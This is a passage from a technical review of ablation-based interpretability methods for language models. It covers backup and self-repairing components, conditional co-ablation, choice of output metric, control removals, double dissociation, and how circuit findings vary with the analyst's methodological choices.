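Deleting fewer directions limits the damage. With 32 directions deleted, the small Dyck transformer lost 0.83, against 0.04 for a random subspace, a clear separation. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, lost 0.57 against 0.28. But nesting depth is still readable at that point. Even after 100 directions were deleted, new probes in the Dyck models had accuracies of 0.31 to 0.45, where chance is about 0.09. None of the deletions on this task removed nesting depth completely, and the largest did heavy damage even when the directions were random.

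## Redundant and backup components

Removing a component can delete everything it carries and leave the model in a fairly ordinary state, yet barely reduce the output, because other components can produce the same output. In the example with *a* and *b*, component *a* wrote the whole output of 2.0, but removing it lowered the output by only 0.6. If *b* wrote 2.0 instead of 1.4 whenever *a* failed, removing *a* would not lower the output. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a component was inactive.

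### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation distinguish two cases of this kind. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's hits nothing. His throw is a backup that would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so removing her throw and checking the bottle wrongly suggests that the throw did nothing.

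Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the distinction to neural networks. In his example of overdetermination, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. If either neuron alone can saturate the third, the case resembles the earlier function a + b − ab, and removing just one neuron or computing a gradient won't reveal either cause.

Mueller's example of preemption is the backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, and *b* is the same kind of backup. Here a local score does better than a removal, because the direct contributions, 2.0 for *a* and 0 for *b*, correctly show that *a* is the one that contributed to the output in this run.

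Mueller expects ordinary ablations to find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This holds if the backup is imperfect, as *b* is, but ablations would miss both causes if the backup were perfect.

Researchers had already observed backups in language models when Mueller wrote, but he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing any one component still lowers the output a little. Even so, he argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a fast search, because models may store some kinds of features more redundantly than others. A search by single ablations would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

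### The Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues made the first large comparison of direct contributions and ablation effects. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and went through every attention layer and MLP layer of their 7-billion-parameter model:

1. Run the prompt intact and record how much each layer directly contributes to the logit of the model's preferred next token.
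2. Replace one layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, let the later layers recompute, and repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Record the direct contributions of the later layers again and add up the changes. This sum is the *compensatory effect*.

The two measures of importance agreed well only in the late layers, which have few others after them to respond. Early layers had almost no direct effect but large ablation effects, because so much later computation depends on them. The third step shows why ablating a middle layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. In one case, after the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. At the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of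 the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

Part of this response doesn't come from backups. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the preferred token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is gone. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output y = x + f, where x equals the input u in the intact model:

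- erasure: f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present
- self-repair: f = 0 while x is intact and f = u when x is missing, so y is u in both cases

Removing x costs nothing in either system. But under erasure x achieved nothing on balance, while under self-repair it produced the whole output.

The mix of backup and reduced erasure changes with depth. Direct and compensatory effects were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the response at that layer came from MLPs that erased less, so this close fit provides little evidence about backups.

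The researchers who found the IOI backup heads suspected that dropout caused them, since a network trained with parts randomly missing would benefit from backups. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can still work without it.

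### Imperfect repair of single heads

An entire layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

For *a*, this gives −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, exactly what *b* adds.

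For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed clear self-repair, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly across tokens for the same head. On some tokens the later components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. For one head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the drop caused by ablating it. A fixed correction factor therefore cannot recover a head's contribution from its necessity score.

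Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually still rank at the top even when repair makes the drop from ablating them much smaller. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

They identify two mechanisms. The first is the rescaling just before the unembedding. Write S for the rescaling factor in the intact run and S′ for the factor after ablation. For a head with no later heads or MLPs to respond to it,

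change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (intact logit) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

In an earlier example, a head contributed 1.5 directly to a logit difference of 3.5, and deleting it reduced the factor from 4 to 3.2. The first term is 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, and the second is 1.25 × (−1.5) = −1.875. The total is −1.0, so the logit difference falls by 0.5 less than the head's direct contribution, even though no later component does anything new. The factor shrinks because an influential head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so deleting it shortens the final vector.

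The removal mode affects how often this happens. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% so that extreme values would not dominate the average. Elsewhere they describe the result as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes restore half of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

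The second mechanism is *anti-erasure* by individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's lost direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

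This concentration is partly due to selection, since the most helpful neuron is chosen afterwards from thousands of small changes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out, so the repairs of the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's. The helpful neurons also differ from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

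A drop smaller than the direct contribution can come from a backup, reduced erasure or rescaling, but only a backup means that another component can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda warn that much apparent repair may be a by-product of putting the model into an unnatural state, but they also find signs of real spare capacity. The IOI backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text, and they start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read. This is consistent with each layer improving a running guess, so that a later head can do a task that an earlier one leaves undone. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't fit this account because they seem to have no such replacements.

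### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup only matters after another component fails, a natural way to look for it is to make that component fail first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a score. A researcher supplies a *primary set* S of components, and the method measures how much the effect of removing each other component u grows once S is gone. With z(M) for the model's logits when the set M is removed,

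- effect of u in the intact model: δ(u) = z(nothing removed) − z(u removed)
- effect of u after S is removed: δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)
- conditional growth of u = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Here E measures the size of a change in logits as the variance of the change over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't affect the variance, and it shouldn't, because the probabilities stay the same. The score can be computed without labelled correct answers.

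A backup has a small effect at first and a large one later, so its growth is positive. A component that matters equally in both conditions has zero growth, even if it is important. E measures only the size of an effect, so a component that helps at first and later does equal harm also has zero growth.

The study proves that some information about the intact model can't separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Take a model with logits

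z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is a fixed direction. A further component n has no effect on z. Both b and n have an activation of 1.

In the intact model, q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing b therefore changes nothing, and the slope with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n, so any score computed from a component's activation, slope and single-removal effect must be the same for b and n. When the primary set is removed, q = 0 and the bracket equals b. Removing b then deletes w from the logits, while removing n still changes nothing.

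The proof is sound but narrow. It shows that such a model can exist, but real backups are rarely perfectly dormant. It also covers only those three measurements, so other facts about the intact model, such as where a head attends, could still reveal a backup.

### Interaction terms

The growth in a component's effect has an exact explanation in terms of interactions. Write L(M) for the loss in output from removing the set M. For two components, the interaction is whatever the joint loss contains beyond the separate losses:

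I(a, b) = L(a and b) − L(a) − L(b)

In the toy model, the effect of removing *a* is 0.6, the effect of removing *b* is 0, and the effect of removing both is 2.0. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.4. Once *a* is gone, the effect of removing *b* is its effect in the intact model plus the interaction, 0 + 1.4 = 1.4. If we measure the size of an effect by its square, the conditional growth of *b* is 1.4² − 0² = 1.96.

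A positive interaction means that the components can stand in for each other. It is negative when both are necessary, as in the earlier product ab. (INT, the interaction term for activation patching, has the opposite sign.)

Larger sets of redundant components have higher-order interactions. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three components is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one or two leaves the output at 1, and removing all three lowers it to 0. Every pairwise interaction is zero, and the whole drop is a three-way interaction. Testing pairs would show no effect, but if two of the components are removed first, removing the third lowers the output to 0.

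*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this works in general:

effect of u after removing S = sum of I(R and u) over every subset R of S, including the empty one

The proof expands L(S and u) and L(S) into their interactions and subtracts. Every term without u appears in both expansions and cancels, so one conditional measurement includes all the interactions between u and the primary set. The measurement gives only their sum, so it doesn't identify which primary component u stands in for, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

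### Finding the known backups

The main experiment uses the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had labelled three primary name movers and eight backups. Setting the three primary heads to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. (The 5% reported for the original circuit came from different prompts.) Removing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each head separately.

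The direct contributions show how the output survived. Removing the primary heads deleted a contribution of 2.52. The backups' total contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. So slightly more than half of the compensation by heads came from outside the known backup group, presumably in part from heads that stopped suppressing the right name. Some of both gains may also come from rescaling, because each run used its own rescaling factor.

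The study then ranked the 141 non-primary heads in several ways and used AUROC (random guessing scores 0.5) to measure how well each ranking placed the eight backups near the top.

| Ranking of heads | Model state used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the primary set | Primary set removed | 0.758 |
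| Change in the GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional growth | Both | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with the primary heads | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Subtracting the effect in the intact model accounts for the increase from 0.758 to 0.941, and the same subtraction improves a gradient score by nearly as much. The methods in the last two rows find the backups without removing anything, which shows the limits of the proof. However, they require knowing which heads are primary or which token is the answer.

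Although the AUROC was 0.941, only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and about six in the top twenty.

Earlier researchers had identified the backups by removing the name movers, so the labels may favour a method that does the same. The study therefore used a second reference set of five heads, chosen from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. On those heads, conditional growth scored 0.983 and single removal scored 0.444.

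The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the study picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change in output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of about 0.40, below chance.

The method can't choose the primary set, so a researcher has to know part of the circuit already. An incomplete set did no harm here, with scores of 0.94 for one name mover and 0.97 for two. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

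### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

Heads that match old labels may not be the ones that compensate. A more direct test is to remove the primary heads and hold a chosen group of heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they can't adjust to the removal. Any further drop in performance shows how much that group was compensating.

| Eight heads held at their intact outputs | Further loss in logit difference | Known backups among them |
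|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Highest conditional growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Highest GradDrop score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Most correlated activity | 1.97 | 3 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads with the highest conditional growth carry some of the repair, but two other selections of heads carried more, including one with no known backup heads. Conditional growth therefore doesn't identify the heads most responsible for the repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* concludes that a large loss in this test doesn't identify the backup branch, which is right, because a head that stops suppressing the answer would also produce a large loss.

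Results outside this circuit are weaker. The study compared conditional growth with repair, measured one head at a time, for four kinds of primary head and three prompt formats each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, the study removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads. The ten chosen by conditional growth did more damage than random heads in every model, on average 6.70 times as much, but ten chosen by GradDrop in the intact model did 6.86 times as much. The advantage of conditioning is therefore well established for finding the IOI backups but not yet for finding redundancy in general.

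### Choosing a remedy

Several other procedures also deal with redundancy, and they give different numbers for *a* and *b* because they measure different things.

| Remedy | Result in the toy model | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group removal | Removing both costs 2.0 | Does the model need at least one of these? | One run per group, with exponentially many groups |
| Conditional co-ablation | Effect of *b* grows from 0 to 1.4 | What matters once this set is gone? | About two runs per component, plus a known primary set |
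| Shapley averaging | 1.3 for *a*, 0.7 for *b* | How much does each matter on average as others come and go? | 2^n runs for n components, or a sample of them |
| Freezing later components | Removing *a* costs 2.0 | What did this one contribute without any response? | One recorded run, plus one run per component |
| Holding witness variables fixed | *a* is a cause, *b* is not | Did this one help produce this output? | A search over sets of variables to hold |

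Group removal is the most direct remedy when a researcher already suspects a group. Without a suspicion, the search is large, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component to the group at a time. This can fail in the case it is meant for, because under perfect overdetermination removing any single component has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one. He also recommends testing in both directions, by removing components and by activating them where they are inactive. In his saturated example, switching on either neuron while both are off produces the full output. Activation takes only one more run per component, but it can't distinguish a component that is in use from an idle backup, since both can produce the output.

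The Shapley value for *a* is 1.3, the average of the losses from removing it with *b* in place (0.6) and with *b* already gone (2.0). The losses for *b* are 0 and 1.4, which average 0.7, and the two values add up to the full output. Computing exact values would take 2,048 runs for the eleven name movers and backups, and more than 10^43 for all 144 heads, so larger applications have to sample. The 0.7 for *b* is reasonable for someone planning for component failures, but it is misleading as an explanation of this run because *b* wrote nothing.

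Freezing all later components gives the removed component's direct effect, but it also stops them from using that component as they normally would. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing only the normalisation, which can be more informative because it removes one source of apparent repair. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this on IOI, the known backups kept about 81% of their conditional growth and the AUROC rose to 0.983, so rescaling by the normalisation doesn't explain the backup effect there.

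The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of a cause allows some variables, the *witnesses*, to be held at their actual values while the suspected cause is changed. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate this with a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if her credit were good, the bank would reject her without checking it. Neither change alone would get her the loan, although her gender plainly caused the rejection. But if we hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check, a male Alice gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Her credit is not a cause under any choice of witnesses.

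The same test works for *a* and *b*. Suppose the model answers correctly when its output is above 1. Setting *a* to 0 brings in *b*, and the output is 1.4, so the answer is still correct. Removing *a* while holding *b* at its actual value of 0 gives an output of 0, so *a* is a cause of the correct answer. While *a* is in place, switching *b* between its two possible values never changes the answer. A witness set can hold the backup fixed while other later components respond. Unlike a complete freeze, this preserves the indirect effects of an early head.

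When an outcome is overdetermined, holding other events fixed as they actually happened does not isolate a single cause. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, removing Suzy's throw while holding Billy's fixed still leaves a broken bottle. Halpern's definition then counts the two throws together as the cause, so finding it requires removing them as a group.

The number of possible witness sets doubles with each added variable. Urbaniak and colleagues average over sampled sets instead of searching for one that reveals the dependence, which yields a graded score. In their scaling test, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Within an hour, sampling could handle up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and at 89 it gave the right attribution 85% of the time. Small sets were enough in those models because adding variables to a working witness set left it working.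 Transformers aren't guaranteed to have this property, and if only a few rare sets reveal the dependence, sampling can take as much computation as the full search. Holding a backup at its intact value after removing the primary component also creates a combination that the model never produces on its own, so the risks of unnatural states apply here.

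## Output measures, control removals and specificity

Redundancy can make an important component look unimportant. A large drop in the measured output is also not enough to show that the removed component serves the behaviour under study. Much of the drop can come from the scale on which researchers measure the output, or from damage that almost any removal of the same size would cause.

### One removal on several scales

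Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its margin is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). Here are two removals that each lower the margin by 4:

| Output measure | Margin falls from 6 to 2 | Margin falls from 2 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.998 to 0.881 | 0.881 to 0.119 |
| Log-probability | −0.002 to −0.127 | −0.127 to −2.127 |
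| Accuracy on this prompt | still right | now wrong |

When the margin starts at 6, the removal reduces it by two thirds, to 2, and lowers the probability of the correct answer by 12 percentage points without changing accuracy. When the margin starts at 2, the removal reduces it to −2, lowers that probability by 76 percentage points and flips the answer. The component may contribute exactly the same amount in both cases, and the different results may come entirely from the rest of the model.

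*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference for exploratory work, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so tend to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. Accuracy is riskier when many components contribute to the answer. Removing any one of them may leave the answer correct, so they all look unimportant, or only one removal may happen to change the answer, so that component looks like the only one that matters. Accuracy is better suited to a final check on a whole circuit, to see whether the model still answers correctly.

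Ablation can also have little measurable effect because the model can hardly do the task to begin with, and so has little performance to lose. Huang saw this floor effect on an arithmetic task in both GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2.

The logit difference can also mislead. Removing a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change it, even if the model no longer predicts a name. On a corrupted prompt, where the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, a patch that only damages the model can move the difference from −4 towards 0, which looks like a partial recovery.

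The choice of measure can change where a model appears to do something. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, to locate the recall of facts. The last token of the subject stood out much more in probability than in logit difference, with a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22. The paper also argues that probability can overlook components that work against the right answer. If the probability starts at 0.02, such a component can lower it by at most 0.02, however far it moves the logit.

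### Labels or the intact model's own answers

Suppose an intact model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an ablation turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy against the true labels is still 80%, so that measure shows no effect. Comparing the ablated model's answers with the intact model's shows that 20 changed.

Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Removing the source of the noise doesn't worsen the model's average score against the labels, but it does worsen its score against the intact model's outputs. An explanation of how the model solves the task can therefore leave the noise out, but an explanation of what this particular model computes must include it.

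Li and Janson prefer to compare against the intact model's outputs, partly because this takes fewer examples. A text shows only one actual next word at each point, while the intact model gives a probability for every word. They also point out that a model may trade some performance on one task for better performance on others. A circuit that omits the components responsible for this trade-off could then beat the full model on the labels, and a search based on labels would discard components that do affect the model's answers. However, comparing against the intact outputs also counts changes unrelated to the task as damage. The same runs yield both scores, so there is little reason to report only one.

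Under either standard, averaging hides effects of opposite sign. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, examined this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. The original study reported 87%, but on single prompts the share ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of per cent. So the circuit matches the model on average but overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

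A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. Miller and colleagues also found substantially higher faithfulness on the IOI circuit when they computed the percentages first.

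### Control removals

Removing any part of a network may do some damage, so a drop in performance means little unless it is compared with the drops from other removals. The simplest control is to remove the same number of components at random. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five selected heads lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6%, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

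Picking the five largest of 144 noisy drops can inflate a result, because some of those drops are large by luck. Huang therefore chose his five copying heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, comparing them with 1,000 random sets of heads and with sets from the same layers. Removing the selected heads still did far more damage than removing the controls (p = 0.001, about the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow).

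A random control matched only on the number of components can be badly misleading. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model whose other layers use a linear mechanism that needs less compute. Perplexity rose to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, which made the attention layers look far more dispensable than randomly chosen ones. But that average comes from five draws, one of which included layer 0 and gave 204,370. The other four averaged about 350. Compared with those four, removing the attention layers did more damage, which reverses the conclusion.

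A control that matches depth avoids this problem. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 "receiver heads", which focus their attention sharply on a few places and are most common in late layers. For every layer that lost *k* receiver heads, the control removed *k* other heads from the same layer. In some late layers, most heads were receivers, so there were too few others to remove. If 60% of a layer's heads are receivers, only 40% are not, so a control of equal size must include receivers that make up at least 20% of the layer's heads.

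Components with large outputs may also do more damage than those with small ones, whatever information they carry. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which ablates features of a sparse autoencoder, adds random features to its control set until

| ‖control contribution‖ − ‖target contribution‖ | ≤ τ · ‖target contribution‖

where each contribution is the vector that a set of features adds to the residual stream, ‖·‖ is its length and τ is a tolerance. The two removals then take out about the same amount of activation.

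The result of a control removal can depend on which measure of size is used to match the heads. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output matrices had a similar norm. Even so, a regression on three measures of a head's size and variability, plus a text-copying score, accounted for only 15% of the variation in damage across the 32 heads in that layer. A drop in score can also be misleading without a control. On a simulated walking task in the same study, removing any of four heads of interest lowered the score by 6 to 25 points, but removing control heads lowered it by 20 to 25.

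*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) draws its controls from the same layers as the selected heads and matches them on several observable features. Intervening on the selected copying heads changed the output measure by 1.092, while intervening on each of 200 control sets changed it by between −0.023 and 0.056. In another comparison, the selected heads ranked at the 99th percentile of the controls, so a few control sets had at least as large an effect.

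### Controls that do as much damage

If removing the selected components harms the behaviour much more than removing the controls does, the selected components matter more than similar ones. But the behaviour may still have suffered only because the removal damaged the whole model.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing the attention key weights in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-3-1B-IT cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while removing an equal number of random weights left it at 27.3. The key weights clearly matter more than random ones. But the control models were almost undamaged on this measure, and any badly damaged model might give very short answers, so the contrast is weak evidence that key weights have a specific role in response length.

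A stronger control would be to remove random weights until some general measure, such as the loss on ordinary text, became as bad as after the targeted removal, and then compare the two models on the behaviour of interest. The random removal will usually have to be larger, so it can match the targeted one in damage or in number of weights, but seldom in both. The earlier study of backup heads similarly compared the name movers with random sets of three heads whose removal did comparable damage to the task.

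One can also look at how the damage is distributed. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used language models to predict recorded brain activity, then removed parameters spread proportionally over layers and component types. Prediction worsened most in language-selective brain regions, which the study takes as evidence against indiscriminate damage. This inference is reasonable, but prediction had less room to worsen in regions that the intact model already predicted poorly, so the pattern may partly be a floor effect.

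### Specificity and double dissociation

A removal is *specific* to a task if it harms that task and spares others. Removing the five heads from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* passes one test of specificity, since it lowered general performance by only 1.0%. But it lowered performance on plain arithmetic by 60.2%, more than on the GSM8K problems the study used to find the heads. The heads seem to contribute to something that both kinds of maths require, so naming them after GSM8K would be misleading.

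If a removal impairs one task but spares another, that is weak evidence of specificity when the spared task is easier. If a model has a margin of 1 on task A and 10 on task B, a removal that lowers both margins by 2 will flip only the answer to A. Researchers who study brain injuries face the same problem. They look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs A but spares B and another impairs B but spares A, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

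The classic contrast is between two language disorders, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes Broca's as effortful, ungrammatical speech with comparatively good comprehension, and Wernicke's as fluent speech with disrupted meaning. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) treats a double dissociation as strong evidence that two brain areas are dedicated to different processes.

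In a network, that inference can fail. Suppose two tasks use the same two components, *x* and *y*, both equal to 1:

- margin on task A = 3*x* + *y* − 2
- margin on task B = *x* + 3*y* − 2

| Run | Margin on A | Margin on B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 2 | both |
| *x* set to 0 | −1 | 1 | B only |
| *y* set to 0 | 1 | −1 | A only |

Accuracy shows a perfect double dissociation, although each task depends on both components. The margins show this shared dependence, because each removal lowers one task's margin by 3 and the other's by 1. Redundancy can also hide shared dependence. If both tasks use a component but only task A has a backup for it, the component will look specific to task B. A double dissociation therefore shows that two removals have different patterns of effects across the tasks, but it doesn't show that the tasks run on separate systems.

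### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit in turn and tested the model on every task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two from Gemma 2, two from Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B) and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

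For each task, they scored all components on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% per example. The task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this at two levels of detail, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once with single MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is a form of integrated gradients with a corrupted prompt as the baseline. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer.

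The study reports three properties:

- *Consistency* is the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the accuracy lost beyond that of a random control with the same number and types of parts, as a fraction of the intact accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the drop from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five, in percentage points.

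| Parts and scoring method | Median consistency | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but hardly any neurons recur. The rerun with mean ablation gives nearly the same results, so the arbitrary choice of zero as a replacement value doesn't explain them.

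The Gemma results deserve less weight than the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A control from outside the circuit can include at most two MLP blocks, so it can't match the circuit's composition. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must also share at least 22, which leaves little room for specificity. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits of different tasks overlap by only 45–49%, yet the specificity gap is just −0.6 to 2.7 points under zero ablation. A floor effect could also contribute to this small gap, since two removals that both reduce accuracy to its minimum can't differ in accuracy.

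Li and Subramani therefore also removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. For the remaining tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks, which plausibly do general work that every task needs. If so, the circuits aren't wrong, but a drop in accuracy from removing one is little evidence of how the model does that task in particular.

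A circuit built from the parts that examples share can also miss the part that produces the answer. In a further test on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, removing the 256 features common to most IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

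### Results that depend on the analyst's choices

In the same study, the two scoring methods often selected different components for the same task. Their circuits for a given task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the same circuit can get very different faithfulness scores depending on how the ablation is done. The IOI circuit's score rose when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, and fell when they used resampled values instead of means or ablated every token position. In the version closest to the circuit's original definition, the median score was well above 100%.

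They also showed that the right circuit can depend on the removal mode. One of their test models, compiled with Tracr, computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head supplies only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which deletes that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical value. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods had seemed imperfect. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference and the methods used the same kind of ablation.

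*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together on the IOI task in GPT-2 small: discovery objective, ablation method, type of corrupted prompt, evaluation metric, the threshold that sets circuit size, prompt variant and random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit under the study's rules. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gave the circuit's size class and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

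The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in early layers (41.1% of cases), followed by a small circuit in late layers (28.5%). Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced disagreement more than holding any other single choice constant, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

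Much of this instability concerns circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits carry information about the model, but a filing about where a behaviour is located would still depend heavily on who did the analysis.

To test whether different circuits might still do the same thing, Mahale recorded which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale infers that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

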